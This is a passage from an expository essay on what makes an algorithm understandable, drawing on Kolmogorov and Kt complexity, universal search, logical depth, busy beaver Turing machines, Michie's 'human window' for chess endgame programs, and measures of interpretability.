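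### The recipe and the trained model

Some networks can also be described briefly by the procedure that produced them. In the comments on *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, a reader suggested that a person could retrain a network by hand. Barnett replied that the person would get a different network unless they had memorised the initial weights. The reader answered that the person could run the random number generator by hand too. Barnett expected the random seed to be big and complicated, and added that the person would also have to memorise all the training data and labels.

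He was probably wrong about the seed, which is usually a single number of a few bytes, but right about the data. For the digit network, if the code has 100 lines of 40 characters and each picture value and label takes one byte, the sizes are roughly these:

| Item | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Training code | 4,000 |
| Random seed | 8 |
| Labels | 60,000 |
| Pictures | 47,040,000 |
| Trained network, for comparison | 106,000 |

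The recipe is more than 400 times as long as the network it produces, and code makes up less than 0.01% of it. Most of each picture is blank, so a computer could compress the pictures a lot, but it would have to shrink them by a factor of more than 400 to make the recipe as short as the network.

Some recipes need far less data. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games. Its recipe consists of the rules of Go, the training code and the seeds. These are tiny compared with its millions of weights, so the weights are highly compressible in Kolmogorov's sense. People know this recipe, but they can't tell from it why the network rates one move above another. This is strong evidence against premise 5 and for Barnett's view that knowing the recipe makes the training transparent but not the model.

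Lillicrap and Kording agree that nobody can say how a trained network chooses a Go move. But they hold that the recipe for training it, which consists of the architecture, the loss function and the learning rule, is what people understand best and what is most worth understanding. Someone who knows the recipe can change it and build networks for other problems, while the weights alone are of little use beyond the task the network already does. They recommend that neuroscientists likewise ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. A person's DNA contains at most about 6 billion bits, many of them redundant, so the rules of development may be compact even if the results of learning are not.

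Barnett therefore disagrees with Lillicrap and Kording less about what people understand than about what they need to understand. An engineer who wants to build a better Go program can use the recipe. Someone who has to decide whether to trust a particular trained model needs to know what that model will do, and could learn this from the recipe only by carrying out the training and running the result.

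### How much error a short description may contain

Short accounts of complicated things usually leave something out or get something wrong. Dennett explored this with six pictures of 900 dots. A program printed five black bars in each, then spoiled a proportion of the dots at random. One can describe such a picture exactly by naming the bars and listing the wrong dots. If 1% of the dots are wrong, the list takes about 73 bits, so the whole description is far shorter than 900 bits. If a quarter are wrong, the list alone takes about 730 bits, and if half are wrong, naming the bars doesn't shorten the description at all. In a similar test by Tyler Millhouse, shown on the website Geometry Matters, six 65 KB pictures of a checkerboard with increasing amounts of noise compress to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB.

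For many purposes nobody needs the list of wrong dots. Dennett points out that people may be satisfied with "bars with 25% noise", or just "bars". He imagines two gamblers who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown has found a more complicated pattern that accounts for most of those errors. Brown calls Jones's pattern a mere appearance. But Jones predicts quickly, so he can place more bets and may end up just as rich. In Dennett's view, the choice between the patterns depends on how dangerous errors are and how much effort a person can put in. Engineers make the same choice when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's.

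Statisticians have a way to weigh brevity against error, which Wilkenfeld adopts. The minimum description length principle says to choose the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the length of the data D when described with its help, including corrections. If 1% of the answers in the parity table are misprints, the rule takes a line and the corrections about 85,000 bits, so the total is still only 8% of the table. The principle also discourages people from mistaking noise for pattern. An elaborate curve may pass closer to 22 measurements than a simple one, but do worse on the next measurement. Wilkenfeld admits that if a person cares only about those 22 measurements, his account favours the elaborate curve.

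The small trees that imitate neural networks look less impressive by this measure. Suppose a network answers yes and no equally often, and a tree agrees with it in 90% of cases. If the errors follow no pattern, correcting them takes about 47% as many bits as listing all the network's answers. At 85% agreement, the figure is 61%. Such a tree is easy to remember but leaves about half of the network's behaviour unexplained.

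Lillicrap and Kording doubt that lossy descriptions are much use for complex systems. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and keep little trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry the effects of a lifetime. They accept that a rough model of eye movements could be useful, but argue that no compact model could perform tasks that depend on a complicated environment. However, a description doesn't have to perform a task to help someone understand the system that does. Jones could use his pattern to decide how to bet, even though it couldn't reproduce the series.

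We can't judge whether a description is good enough by its proportion of errors alone, because one error can matter more than everything the description gets right. Suppose the parity table controls a lock that stays shut whenever the table gives the true parity of the input. Someone then changes a single row, so that one input opens the lock. A person who describes the table as "parity" is right about 1,048,575 of its 1,048,576 rows, but doesn't know how to open the lock, or even that it can be opened. Specifying the changed row would add only about 20 bits to the description.

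## Short descriptions that are hard to find or slow to run

The 20 bits that specify the changed row help only people who know them. Anyone else would have to check the rows one by one, perhaps a million of them, to find the input that opens the lock. A commenter on *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* made the more general point that, under Kolmogorov's definition, an algorithm can be highly compressible even if its short description is too hard for anyone to find in the time available. The commenter thought that Barnett's blank-paper test came closer to "de facto compressibility", which requires a description that people can find.

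### A table made with a secret key

The cipher AES is a clear example. It scrambles messages with a secret key, but a program can also use it to generate long strings of bits that look random. The program encrypts the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on with the same key, and each encryption produces 128 bits. After 8,192 encryptions it has 1,048,576 bits, exactly enough to fill the answer column of a table the size of the parity table.

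Suppose the code for the cipher takes 10,000 bits and the key 128. Together they describe the table in less than 1% of its length. Someone who has both can produce any row, correct misprints and extend the table. To everyone else, the table looks just like the one filled in by tossing a coin.

A person who suspected that this cipher had produced the table could try the keys one by one. The first 256 answers would be enough to recognise the right key. But there are 2^128 keys, about 3.4 × 10^38, and a computer that tried a billion billion every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. Cryptographers know of no much faster method, although nobody has proved that there isn't one.

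Barnett wondered whether his test differed from compressibility, and the cipher table suggests that it does. The table is highly compressible, but someone who studied it for a few hours would fail the blank-paper test. They might pass if they studied the cipher's instructions and the key instead, since the key is only 32 hexadecimal digits long and a careful person could probably work out a row by hand in a day.

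### Kt complexity and universal search

The commenter first suggested using the speed prior to make "de facto compressibility" exact. A prior is the set of probabilities someone assigns before seeing any data. A prior based on Kolmogorov complexity gives a string x a probability of about 2^(−K(x)), however long the shortest program runs. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior also makes strings less probable if they take long to compute. All the strings that the best general search method can't compute within t steps have a total probability of about 1/t.

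Looking back later, the commenter preferred a measure that doesn't involve probabilities. This was Kt complexity, which Leonid Levin introduced in 1973:

Kt(x) = the minimum of |p| + log₂ t, over all programs p that print x,

where |p| is the length of the program in bits and t is the number of steps it takes. Adding one bit to the program raises the sum by as much as doubling its running time.

The program for the cipher table takes 10,128 bits. If each encryption takes about 1,000 steps, the whole table takes about 8 million steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that adds 23 bits. Kt is therefore at most about 10,151 for the cipher table, but almost certainly close to 1,048,600 for the coin-tossed table. The cipher table is still highly compressible by this measure, although the commenter wanted one that would exclude such cases.

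The measure is more useful for estimating how long a search would take. Levin's universal search finds a program for a given string without prior knowledge of the string. In phase k, a computer runs every program p of up to k bits for 2^(k−|p|) steps and checks whether it has printed the string. In phase 30, for example, a 10-bit program gets about a million steps and a 30-bit program gets one. The computer then cuts off all unfinished programs, so those that never stop can't hold up the search, and begins the next phase, in which each program gets twice as many steps.

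A program p that needs t steps will finish as soon as k reaches |p| + log₂ t. For the best program, this is Kt, rounded up to a whole number. Provided that no program in the language is the beginning of another, phase k takes at most 2^k steps in total, and all the earlier phases together take fewer than that. So the search succeeds within about 2^Kt steps, leaving aside the work of checking the outputs. (A computer can also work out Kt itself this way, given enough time, which is impossible for Kolmogorov complexity.)

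If the best program has 20 bits and runs for 1,000 steps, the search takes about two billion steps, or a few seconds on a laptop. For the cipher table, it could take 2^10,151 steps, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Even if the searcher already had the cipher's code and needed only the key, the sum would be 128 + 23 = 151, so the search could take 2^151 steps, or about 3 × 10^45.

So universal search is practical only if 2^Kt is a feasible number of steps, even when Kt is far below the length of the table. A computer that performs a billion billion steps a second completes about 2^85 steps in a year, so a year of universal search is certain to find a description only if Kt is below about 85, whatever the size of the table. If a million-bit table had a Kt of 200, its description would be thousands of times shorter than the table, but universal search would have no realistic chance of finding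 it.

### Faster ways to find a description

The figure 2^Kt is an upper bound, and other methods are often much faster. In an ordinary programming language, the parity rule might take 40 characters, or 320 bits, so universal search could need more than 2^320 steps. But a person who saw the first few rows of the parity table might find the rule in minutes, because they already know about counting and about odd and even numbers.

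In a language with a short instruction for each of these ideas, the program might take only 20 bits. Printing the table takes about 2^25 steps, so universal search would need about 2^45 steps, or about ten hours at a billion steps a second. A difference of 300 bits between two languages hardly matters for the Kolmogorov complexity of a long string, but in a search it can multiply the work by 2^300. So what people already know matters even more for finding a description than for remembering one.

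Knowing where the data came from can help too. Operators of the German army's Enigma cipher machine in the Second World War chose three rotors from a set of five, set a starting position for each and connected pairs of letters with up to ten wires. With ten wires, these choices alone allow about 1.6 × 10^20 settings. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 85-year-old 1941 Enigma-coded message in two days* reports that GPT-6 Astra broke a message that had been public and unsolved since 2005. It used the guess that the message contained the repeated place name "ROSENOW ROSENOW", and wrote a simulator of the Bombe, the wartime machine that codebreakers used to rule out settings inconsistent with a guessed phrase. The guess made the description of the message easier to find, but no shorter.

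Universal search models a machine that tries every program, but people don't look for explanations that way. If 2^Kt is small enough for the search to be feasible, a computer can certainly find a short program, though people may not be able to understand it. A person may still come up with the right idea when 2^Kt is too large for the search to be feasible.

### Logical depth

Some short descriptions are easy to find but take too long to use. Kt penalizes this only slightly, because it counts the logarithm of the running time. Running for 2^100 steps, far more than any existing computer could complete, adds only 100 to the sum.

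In 1988, the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of the running time itself, which he called logical depth. As Complexity Explorer, an education site run by the Santa Fe Institute, defines it, the depth of a string x is the least time in which a nearly shortest program can produce it:

depth(x) = the minimum of t, over all programs p that print x and have |p| ≤ K(x) + s.

Here s is the number of extra bits allowed in a program. Without this allowance, the measure could depend on an accident, such as the shortest program being very slow while another program two bits longer is fast. The post *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) explains that s keeps the depth stable under small changes to the string or the computer. If a string has a depth of a trillion steps with s = 100, every faster program for it contains more than 100 unnecessary bits.

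A string of a million zeros is shallow, because a short loop prints it quickly. The coin-tossed table is also shallow, because almost no program that produces it is shorter than one that contains the whole table and prints it. The cipher table is presumably shallow too, because the cipher produces it in a few million steps given the key. A string can therefore be shallow even though nobody can find its short description.

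Perfect play in Go is probably deep, since nobody knows a short program for it that is much faster than examining every possible game. The weights of AlphaGo Zero may be deep too. The short program that trains them takes an enormous amount of computing, and every known program that prints them quickly already contains them.

Bennett proved a "slow growth law", by which a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. So if AlphaGo Zero's weights are deep, someone who has only the recipe can't produce them quickly. They would have to repeat the training or copy the weights from someone who has done it. This supports Barnett's reply that a transparent training procedure doesn't make the model transparent, although nobody has proved that there is no shortcut.

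### The five-state busy beaver

Small Turing machines present the opposite difficulty to the cipher table. Anyone can read the whole description and follow every step, but the behaviour may be very hard to understand. The best-known examples come from the busy beaver game, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. Players look for the n-state machine that takes the most steps before it stops, starting from a tape of 0s. Machines that never stop don't count.

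No program can work out the record for every n. If one could, people could use it to decide whether any machine stops, by running the machine and seeing whether it exceeded the record, and Turing's work rules out a general method for deciding this. But people have found the record for small numbers of states. For five states it is 47,176,870 steps, by a machine with these rules:

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
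|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, stay in B |
| C | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, stay in D |
| E | stop | write 0, move left, go to A |

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this machine in 1989. A year later, the computer scientist Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove it to be the champion. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how bbchallenge, an online collaboration whose members mostly had no academic post, completed the proof in 2024. The proof covers 181,385,789 machines and is written in Coq, software that checks every step.

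A person could memorise the champion's table in a few minutes and operate the machine on blank paper, so would pass Barnett's test. At one second per step, the full run would take about six and a half years of full-time work. But someone who knew only the table could work for years without finding out whether the machine would ever stop.

In 1993 the mathematician Pascal Michel proved that the table is equivalent to a much simpler procedure. As Brubaker, in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*, presents it, one starts with x = 0 and divides by 3. If the remainder is 0, one replaces x with (5x + 18)/3. If it is 1, one replaces x with (5x + 22)/3. If it is 2, the machine stops. The values of x are

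0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, 196, 334, 564, 946, 1,584, 2,646, 4,416, 7,366, 12,284,

and 12,284 leaves a remainder of 2. These 15 divisions account for all 47 million steps, and a person can do them in a few minutes. The proof also gives the number of steps in each round, so one can work out the total without running the machine. Aaronson, in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, adds that the number of steps grows roughly with the square of x, which is why a few rounds can take so long.

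The table shows how a rule can skip many steps. In state B, the machine moves right over any 1 without changing it and stays in B. If it starts at the left end of a row of 500 1s, it passes the right end after 500 steps. The same holds for a row of any length, and in state D the machine crosses rows to the left in the same way. Combining such facts, we can describe a whole sweep across the tape as one move, and then a long series of sweeps as a single larger move. Each round of Michel's rule is one of these larger moves.

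The rule also explains why the run is so long. One number in three leaves a remainder of 2, so from a typical starting value the procedure would end after about three divisions. If the remainders were random, the chance of lasting 14 divisions would be (2/3)^14, or about 1 in 290. Such luck is less surprising in a champion chosen from so many machines.

Michel's rule is hardly shorter than the ten-entry table, which takes only 44 bits to specify, but it reduces the calculation from 47 million steps to 15 rounds. A measure based only on description length would not reflect this improvement.

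Even with Michel's rule, some questions about the champion remain open. *Problems in number theory from busy beaver competition* (2013) classes its behaviour as Collatz-like. The Collatz problem is whether repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number x with 3x + 1 eventually takes every positive whole number to 1. Nobody has proved that it does. Michel's survey, *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009), explains that which inputs make the champion stop depends on an open problem of the same kind. People know what happens when it starts on a blank tape, but they have no general way to tell whether it stops on other tapes.

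People can also know whether a machine stops without having any such account of it. For most of the machines that never stop, the bbchallenge proof relies on general-purpose programs called deciders. In the most common method, a decider finds a set of situations that includes the starting one, that no step leads out of, and in which the machine never stops. This proves that the machine runs forever but may tell people little else about it.

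These methods failed for 13 machines, and people had to find a separate proof for each. One machine keeps a count at each end of the tape, writing numbers as sums of the Fibonacci numbers 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, and would stop only if the two counts went out of sync. Another begins repeating a pattern for ever after about 5.42 × 10^51 steps. Nobody could have reached that point one step at a time, so researchers found it with programs that skip steps.

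### Antihydra and other six-state machines

For six states, the record remains unknown. One obstacle is a machine called Antihydra, whose behaviour is easy to state. In bbchallenge's description, it starts with 8 and repeatedly adds half of the current number, rounded down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202 and so on. The machine stops if the sequence so far ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

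BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* shows how this rule follows from the machine's table. At one stage, the tape holds two rows of 1s with a 0 between them. In each pass, the machine removes two 1s from the left row and adds three to the right row. When it has used up the left row, the right row is about one and a half times as long as the left row was at the start. A third row serves as a counter, which grows by two after an even number and shrinks by one after an odd number. The machine stops if the counter is already empty when it has to shrink.

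Researchers have followed the rule for 2^38 rounds, about 275 billion, after which the counter was above 2^37. If odd and even numbers came up at random, the chance of a counter at n ever running out would be about 0.618^(n+1). For Antihydra's counter, that is less than one in 10^28,000,000,000. But the numbers aren't random, so this isn't a proof. Blanchard and colleagues warn that poor probabilistic models can predict with certainty that a machine will stop even when people have proved that it never does.

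It would be odd to conclude that nobody understands Antihydra. Programmers have built a 25-state machine that looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742, says there is no such number. The programmers know exactly what their machine does, even though they can't say whether it will stop.

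Until mid-2024, people had only Antihydra's table. Then a bbchallenge contributor called Racheline found its rule, and people have since been in much the same position with Antihydra. Another machine, with 748 states, searches for a contradiction in a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If those axioms are consistent, nobody can use them to prove that the machine never stops. So understanding an algorithm can't require an answer to every question about its behaviour.

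People know the outcome of some six-state machines that nobody could ever run to the end. The current record holder, which a contributor called mxdys discovered in June 2025, takes more steps than anyone could write down as an ordinary number. In a comment on Aaronson's post, the busy beaver researcher Shawn Ligocki explains that it has the same basic structure as the five-state champion. Each round applies some function to a number, checks a remainder, then stops or repeats. The function is essentially multiplication in the five-state champion, but in the new machine it is tetration, which produces towers of powers such as 2^(2^(2^2)).

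Researchers can find the remainder of an enormous power without writing the number out. For example, 2^n divided by 3 leaves a remainder of 1 if n is even and 2 if n is odd, so they only need to know whether n is even. This is easy to tell even when n is itself an enormous power.

BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* counted 1,303 unresolved six-state machines at the end of October 2026. AI systems now help look for rules that describe them. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) presents a system based on Google's Gemini model that looks for patterns in simulated runs, turns them into Collatz-like rules and proves the rules in Lean, another proof checker. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), the system found new rules for 11 machines with no known earlier analysis. It is still unknown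 whether those machines stop.

### What a short description has to do

A short description contributes to understanding only if people can find it, or learn it from someone who has, and can use it in the time they have. The busy beavers show that it must also describe the algorithm's behaviour, not only its code. The five-state champion's table does well on the usual measures. It takes 44 bits, and the logarithm of the running time adds about 26, so with such tables as the programs, Kt is at most about 70. A computer performing a billion billion steps a second could find the table by universal search in less than an hour and then run it in a tiny fraction of a second. But the table doesn't show that the machine's behaviour involves dividing by 3, and people who simulated the machine could watch it stop without knowing why it had run for so long.

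The page of rules for Monte Carlo tree search is more helpful because it describes behaviour, such as favouring moves that have done well so far. If someone translated the same program into the rules of a Turing machine, those rules would no longer refer to moves or games.

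## Programs a person can both grasp and carry out

Someone who has read the page of rules for Monte Carlo tree search knows how it chooses a move, but would need 174 days to choose one by hand. With a look-up table, they could find the move in a minute but would not know why it was good. Donald Michie, who studied machine intelligence at Edinburgh, wanted programs that avoid both problems. In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (1982), he listed intelligibility to the user as a goal for machine learning, in addition to making information more accurate, more plentiful and cheaper or faster to deliver. He used the term "human window" for the range of programs that people can both grasp and carry out.

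### The table that two masters could not beat

Michie took many of his examples from chess endgames, which are small enough for a computer to solve completely but hard enough to trouble experts. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories solved the ending in which one player has a king and queen and the other a king and rook. Friedel (2018), in *How God plays chess*, gives Thompson's account of the method, which works backwards from checkmate:

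1. The program lists every position and marks with a 0 those in which one side is checkmated.
2. It takes back one move from each of these in every possible way and marks the resulting positions with a 1, because the player to move can give mate at once.
3. It marks with a 2 any position in which every legal move leads to a position it has already marked. The player to move will be mated in two half-moves, whatever they do.
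4. It continues in this way until it finds no more positions to mark.

The highest number was 61, so the player with the queen never needs more than 31 moves to win. Michie put the size of the table at about 4 million positions, and Friedel puts it at 1.9 million. Four pieces can stand on 64 squares in 64^4 ways. We double this because either player may be about to move, and divide by eight because turning or reflecting the board changes nothing in this ending, which gives 4.2 million. Michie's figure is therefore about what one gets before removing illegal positions.

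In 1977 Thompson presented his program at a computing conference in Toronto. Michie and Johnston (1984), in *The Creative Computer*, describe how he invited two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, to win with the queen while the machine defended with the rook. Berliner had been world correspondence champion and Day was champion of Canada. Masters can ordinarily count on winning this ending against any human opponent. Every position Berliner and Day faced was a win for their side, but they tried many times without winning.

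The machine's defence looked bizarre to the masters. Players learn never to separate the king from the rook, because the rook needs the king's protection, but the machine repeatedly separated them when that delayed defeat the longest. Berliner and Day wanted to know the ideas behind its play, but Thompson couldn't tell them because the table held only a move for each position. The masters may have struggled partly because they were used to opponents who followed the textbook rule.

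Friedel reports that Walter Browne, a former US champion, also failed to win within 50 moves from one of the two positions that take longest. Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov failed too when Friedel got them to try it together, though he describes that as a hurried attempt in a press room.

### Too little explanation and too much

Thompson's table needs a large memory and almost no calculation. At the other extreme, a program could store only the rules of chess and search every line of play from the position on the board, which takes little memory and an enormous amount of calculation. Michie and Johnston observe that such a program can fully explain its choice of move by printing every line it examined. But the printout might contain a million positions, or a hundred million, and nobody could digest it. They compare this with the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where they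 believe the operators made more mistakes because they were deluged with alarms, meter readings and printouts.

Michie and Johnston place the human window where a program's demands for memory and calculation both match what people have. They give these estimates of human capacities, with errors of around 50%:

| Capacity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Information through any one input or output channel | 30 bits per second |
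| Information a person can have stored by the age of 50 | 10^10 bits |
| Mental discriminations during intellectual work | 18 per second |
| Items in short-term memory | 7 |
| Time to reach a chunk in long-term memory | 2 seconds |
| Recall of successive elements of a chunk | 3 per second |

At 18 discriminations a second, a person would need more than 15 hours just to glance at each of a million positions. The figure for lifetime memory happens to fit Zheng and Meister's later estimate that people perform tasks at about 10 bits per second, since a person who stored everything at that rate for 16 waking hours a day would have about 10^10 bits by the age of 50.

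Michie and Johnston argue that people have to rely on a large stock of things they already know. People calculate about as slowly as they take in new information, so they can't just remember a few compact principles and deduce everything else when they need it. This applies even to experts. Chess masters don't examine more moves than other players, and calculating prodigies find plans that make the arithmetic easy. If this is right, the shortest description of an algorithm is often too short for people, who do better with a longer one that leaves them less to work out.

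However, Thompson's table fits within these estimates. About five bits are enough to specify a move, so 4 million moves take roughly 20 million bits, one five-hundredth of what Michie and Johnston think a person can store by the age of 50. But a person would have to learn the entries one by one, with no idea to connect them, and would still be unable to explain a single move.

Van Emden and Vellino describe the human window in a way that avoids this problem. They ask separately whether a person can understand a program and whether a person can execute it. A person can execute the table. Printed like a telephone directory, it would fill about 10,000 pages at 400 entries a page, and a reader could find any entry with 22 yes-or-no questions. But the table gives no reason for a move, which may even look wrong to a master. With full search, a person can easily check that the program contains the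 rules of chess and the principle that what is good for one player is bad for the other, but they can't follow all the lines to the end of the game. The human window contains the programs that a person can both understand and execute.

### Four programs for one endgame

Van Emden and Vellino describe two programs that lie between the extremes. One replaces the table with rules. Its builder collects all the positions with the same best move and uses machine learning to find features those positions share. A rule then gives that move whenever the features are present.

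The other program divides the endgame into a series of smaller games, each with its own goal, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. A few simple criteria determine which goal to pursue in the current position, and a short search finds a way to reach it. Michie had developed a system for writing such programs, called Advice Language.

Dividing the game into stages saves a great deal of work. Suppose each turn has ten possible moves and a win takes 30 turns, counting both players' moves. A full search must cover 10^30 lines of play. If an expert can divide the win into ten stages of three turns each, each stage has only 1,000 lines, for a total of 10,000. At ten seconds a line, a person could search one stage in less than three hours.

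| Program | Memory | Calculation | Can a person understand it? | Can a person execute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up table | Most | Least | No | Yes |
| Full search | Least | Most | Yes | No |
| Rules that match positions to moves | Moderate | Moderate | If the features make sense to people | Yes |
| Rules that match positions to goals, plus short searches | Moderate | Moderate | Yes | Yes, if the stages are short enough |

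Van Emden and Vellino argue for these judgements but don't test them on people. A learning program may well pick out features that no chess player would recognise, and if the game were divided into very many stages, a person couldn't remember them all.

Some tasks may have no program that a person can both grasp and carry out. In *Validation of Machine-Oriented Strategies in Chess Endgames*, Niblett (1982) looked for strategies that were based on chess players' knowledge and provably correct, meaning that a player who follows them never gets a worse result than the starting position allows. He found such a strategy for king and pawn against king and proved it correct. King and rook against king and knight was much harder. Ivan Bratko had written a table of advice for the player with the knight, then a second version after errors were found in the first, and Niblett showed that the second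 was also wrong. Niblett concluded that trying to build a correct strategy this way led to a system that was difficult to modify and "conceptually opaque". He thought a richer model of the endgame was needed, so the fault may have been in the method rather than the endgame.

Niblett also found that people play even simple endgames incorrectly quite often, and almost never in the fewest possible moves. Whether a person can both grasp and carry out a program therefore depends on how well it has to play. A person who takes 40 moves to win with the queen, when 31 would have been enough, has still won. A strategy that always wins may be simple enough to remember, even if winning in the fewest moves every time would take a strategy too complex to remember.

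### Whether economy favours programs people can follow

Van Emden and Vellino claim that programs near the human window are also the cheapest to run. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Plot every program that plays the endgame on a graph, with memory on one axis and calculation on the other. Discard any program if another needs less of one and no more of the other.
2. The programs that remain form a curve. Programmers can speed up full search by storing results that it would otherwise calculate again, and can shrink the table by compressing it. Each further step helps less than the one before, so the curve bends towards the corner where both costs are low.
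3. On a similar graph, the best computers available for a fixed price form a curve that bends the other way, because manufacturers can trade speed for memory.
4. If the price is gradually raised from zero, the first computer able to play the endgame will have moderate amounts of both. It will run a program from the middle of the range.
5. Programs in the middle use concepts that mean something to people, so introducing such concepts saves money.

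They admit that this requires an idealised market that sells computers of every size, however small. Even the cheapest real computer can hold Thompson's whole table, so writing rules for this endgame saves no money.

The last step is also doubtful, because a program with moderate demands can still be unintelligible. Compressing the table with a general-purpose method moves it towards the middle of the range but makes it harder to read. The digit network also lies between the extremes, but hardly anyone would claim to understand how it works.

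Michie himself expected economic pressure to push the other way. He and Johnston predicted that cheap memory would tempt people to build huge tables of questions and answers, and argued that designers should give up some performance for transparency. They thought this loss acceptable because machines keep getting cheaper relative to people.

Cheap memory has indeed encouraged the use of lookup tables for chess endgames. Friedel reports that programmers have solved all endings with up to seven pieces and stored them in databases of 500 trillion positions. One file format needed an eighth of the space of earlier ones, and a later format needed a seventh of that. By 2018 players could buy all the five-piece endings and 27 of the most important six-piece ones on four DVDs. Friedel calls the moves of programs that use these databases completely incomprehensible.

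### Operators who could not follow their controller

Opacity does little harm in a game, and Michie and Johnston also accept it in simple industrial jobs. A manager whose program schedules better than he could has little reason to examine how it works. Opacity becomes a problem when somebody has to decide whether the program has gone wrong.

In the 1970s the steel company Hoogovens had this difficulty with a hot-strip rolling mill. Van Emden and Vellino retell the story from a 1977 *New Scientist* article by Hedley Voysey. On each line of the mill, a hot slab of steel passed through a series of rollers that pressed it into a thin sheet. As the steel got thinner, each roller had to run faster than the last, and errors in speed could cause extremely costly stoppages. Human operators controlled the speeds at first, but the company thought a computer could do better because accurate mathematical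 models of the process were available.

The computer's performance was still unsatisfactory, so the company kept the operators as supervisors who could override it if they suspected a malfunction. But the operators couldn't understand what the line did under computer control. They were tempted to intervene when it was running with the higher accuracy its designers had intended. After they learned not to intervene, they failed to do so when they should have.

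More generally, Bainbridge (1983) describes how designers may see operators as unreliable and inefficient, yet still expect them to take over from an automatic system in abnormal conditions.

The Hoogovens operators needed to understand the purpose of the controller's adjustments well enough to tell an unusual but correct one from a fault, but they didn't need to repeat its calculations. Michie and Johnston imagine two supervisors in a factory or a defence system who see the equivalent of a king separated from its rook and ask each other whether the system is malfunctioning. A table can't help them decide. The same worry can keep people from using a program at all. Michie and Johnston mention a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain that could have saved lives. Because it couldn't explain its conclusions, doctors used it only under pressure from higher authority.

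### Measuring whether a program fits

Michie's successors tried to measure the human window. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues define a program's comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people can apply it to new cases after studying it briefly, without looking at it again. This resembles the blank-paper test that Barnett proposed a year later, but it scores a group of people instead of passing or failing one person.

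They tested people on logic programs, which consist of if-then rules about relations such as "parent of". People found more complex programs harder to use, as well as programs whose rules contained invented relations with meaningless names. In another experiment, participants could not work out a relation from examples alone, but could apply it correctly once they had the rule that a learning program had found. Some rules, like the winning method for Nim, are therefore hard for people to discover but easy to use. The result also meets Michie's standard from the 1980s that a learning program should be able to teach people what it has learned and so improve their performance.

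Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021) asked in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* when such teaching fails. They proposed a "cognitive window" that limits both the complexity of a program and the mental effort of carrying it out. The limit on effort matters because a program doesn't help someone who can solve the problem more easily from first principles. Participants learned to play simple two-player games, some by themselves and some with the help of machine-learned rules. People given rules within both limits did significantly better than those who learned alone, while people given rules outside the window did significantly worse, which shows that even an accurate explanation can be harmful.

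Lalor and Guo (2022), in *Measuring algorithmic interpretability*, calculate a score without testing anyone. They break an algorithm into operations that a given group of people already knows, and add up

e^(c + p + 1)

over all the operations, where c is the number of special conditions to keep in mind and p is the number of earlier operations that feed into this one. They chose an exponential because working memory quickly becomes overloaded, but allow that another formula might serve.

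Their example is a shop's total revenue. Someone who knows only addition and multiplication has to multiply each price by the quantity sold, which scores e, then add up the results, which scores e^2. Someone who knows the dot product, which multiplies two lists item by item and adds up the results, has just one operation to perform. The scores for three versions of the task are:

| Task | Knows addition and multiplication | Also knows the dot product |
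|---|---|---|
| Revenue from all items | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| Only items priced above $10 | 27.5 | 7.4 |
| Only items priced above $10 with more than 100 sold | 74.7 | 20.1 |

A higher score means the algorithm is harder to understand. Lalor and Guo prove that a computer can calculate the score for any algorithm and any group, and that the score never rises when people learn more operations. They don't show that people find the third task seven times as hard as the first.

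The score also covers only one side of the human window. Lalor and Guo point out that repeating a step another 1,000 times makes more work for a computer but leaves the score unchanged, since the idea is the same. Monte Carlo tree search would therefore get the same score with ten rounds as with 10,000. (Kt, by contrast, does take running time into account.)

Trained networks raise a further problem, because the score can leave out what training has stored in their weights. For someone who knows matrix multiplication (many dot products done together), the digit network consists of about six operations in a row: three matrix multiplications, two applications of the units' rule and a choice of the largest output. If the weights count as data, as the prices do, the first operation scores e and the other five score e^2 each, for a total of about 40, only twice the score of the third revenue task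 for the same person. The score then measures only how hard it is to understand what a network of this type does with its weights.

### Bringing people up to the machine

People do learn new concepts, although Michie and Johnston held that people's mental structures can't be changed and that designers must therefore change the machine's. For example, the chess player Peter Leko, then 14, was staying at Friedel's house and said he could of course win the endgame of queen against rook with the queen. He failed against the computer. That night he worked out the strategy in his head, lying in bed in the dark. At breakfast he announced that he had found it, and he proved it by playing flawlessly against the computer.

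Although this is a single anecdote about an exceptional player, it suggests that the ending has a winning method small enough for a person to hold in mind, even though Thompson's table didn't contain it in any readable form and the masters in Toronto hadn't found it. Leko had no explanation from the computer, only its moves, his memory of how he had failed and what he already knew about chess.

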